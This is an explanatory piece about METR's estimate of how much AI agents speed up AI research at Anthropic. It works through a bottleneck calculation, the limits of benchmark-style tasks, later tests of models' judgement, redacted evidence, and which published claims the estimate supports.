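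An agent that can't run a research project can still double its speed. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 70 go on engineering and 30 on choosing experiments and interpreting them. If agents make the engineering four times as fast but don't help with the other 30 hours, the project takes 70 ÷ 4 + 30, or 47.5 hours, which is 2.1 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would still take 30 hours, so the speed-up is limited to about 3.3 times.

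METR's measure also favours work that agents do well. Developers can improve a model on well-specified tasks by training it on problems with checkable answers, and agents can search for training settings that raise a score, as they did on the scored alignment problems. A company could double its progress on the index this way without any agent having an original idea. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on this kind of optimisation.

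METR's later tests found a similar divide in the newest models' abilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that need judgement to METR's usual set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That account gives no human score for designing evaluations, and plenty of evaluations that people propose would also be judged not useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that six models, including the two in the title, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work. Epoch AI set and applied that standard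 itself, but the finding makes it less likely that the earlier failures occurred only because the models were older.

It is harder to say how long both findings will hold. The worked example implies that the acceleration should level off if judgement stays a human job. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. The increase could continue if cheap experiments let researchers replace some of their judgement with trial and error, or if the agents' judgement improves.

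Outsiders can't check that part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that there were redactions, so there is no sign that the redactions hid a different conclusion. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

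METR's estimate *stands as stated*, because METR limits it to well-specified tasks, names the earlier period and gives a wide range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That claim *stands in a narrower form*, because it leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and treats an average over 19 months as the pace of one year earlier. If someone cites the estimate to claim that agents can now replace Anthropic's researchers, that claim is *not supported by its baseline*, because those researchers were working throughout the period METR measured.
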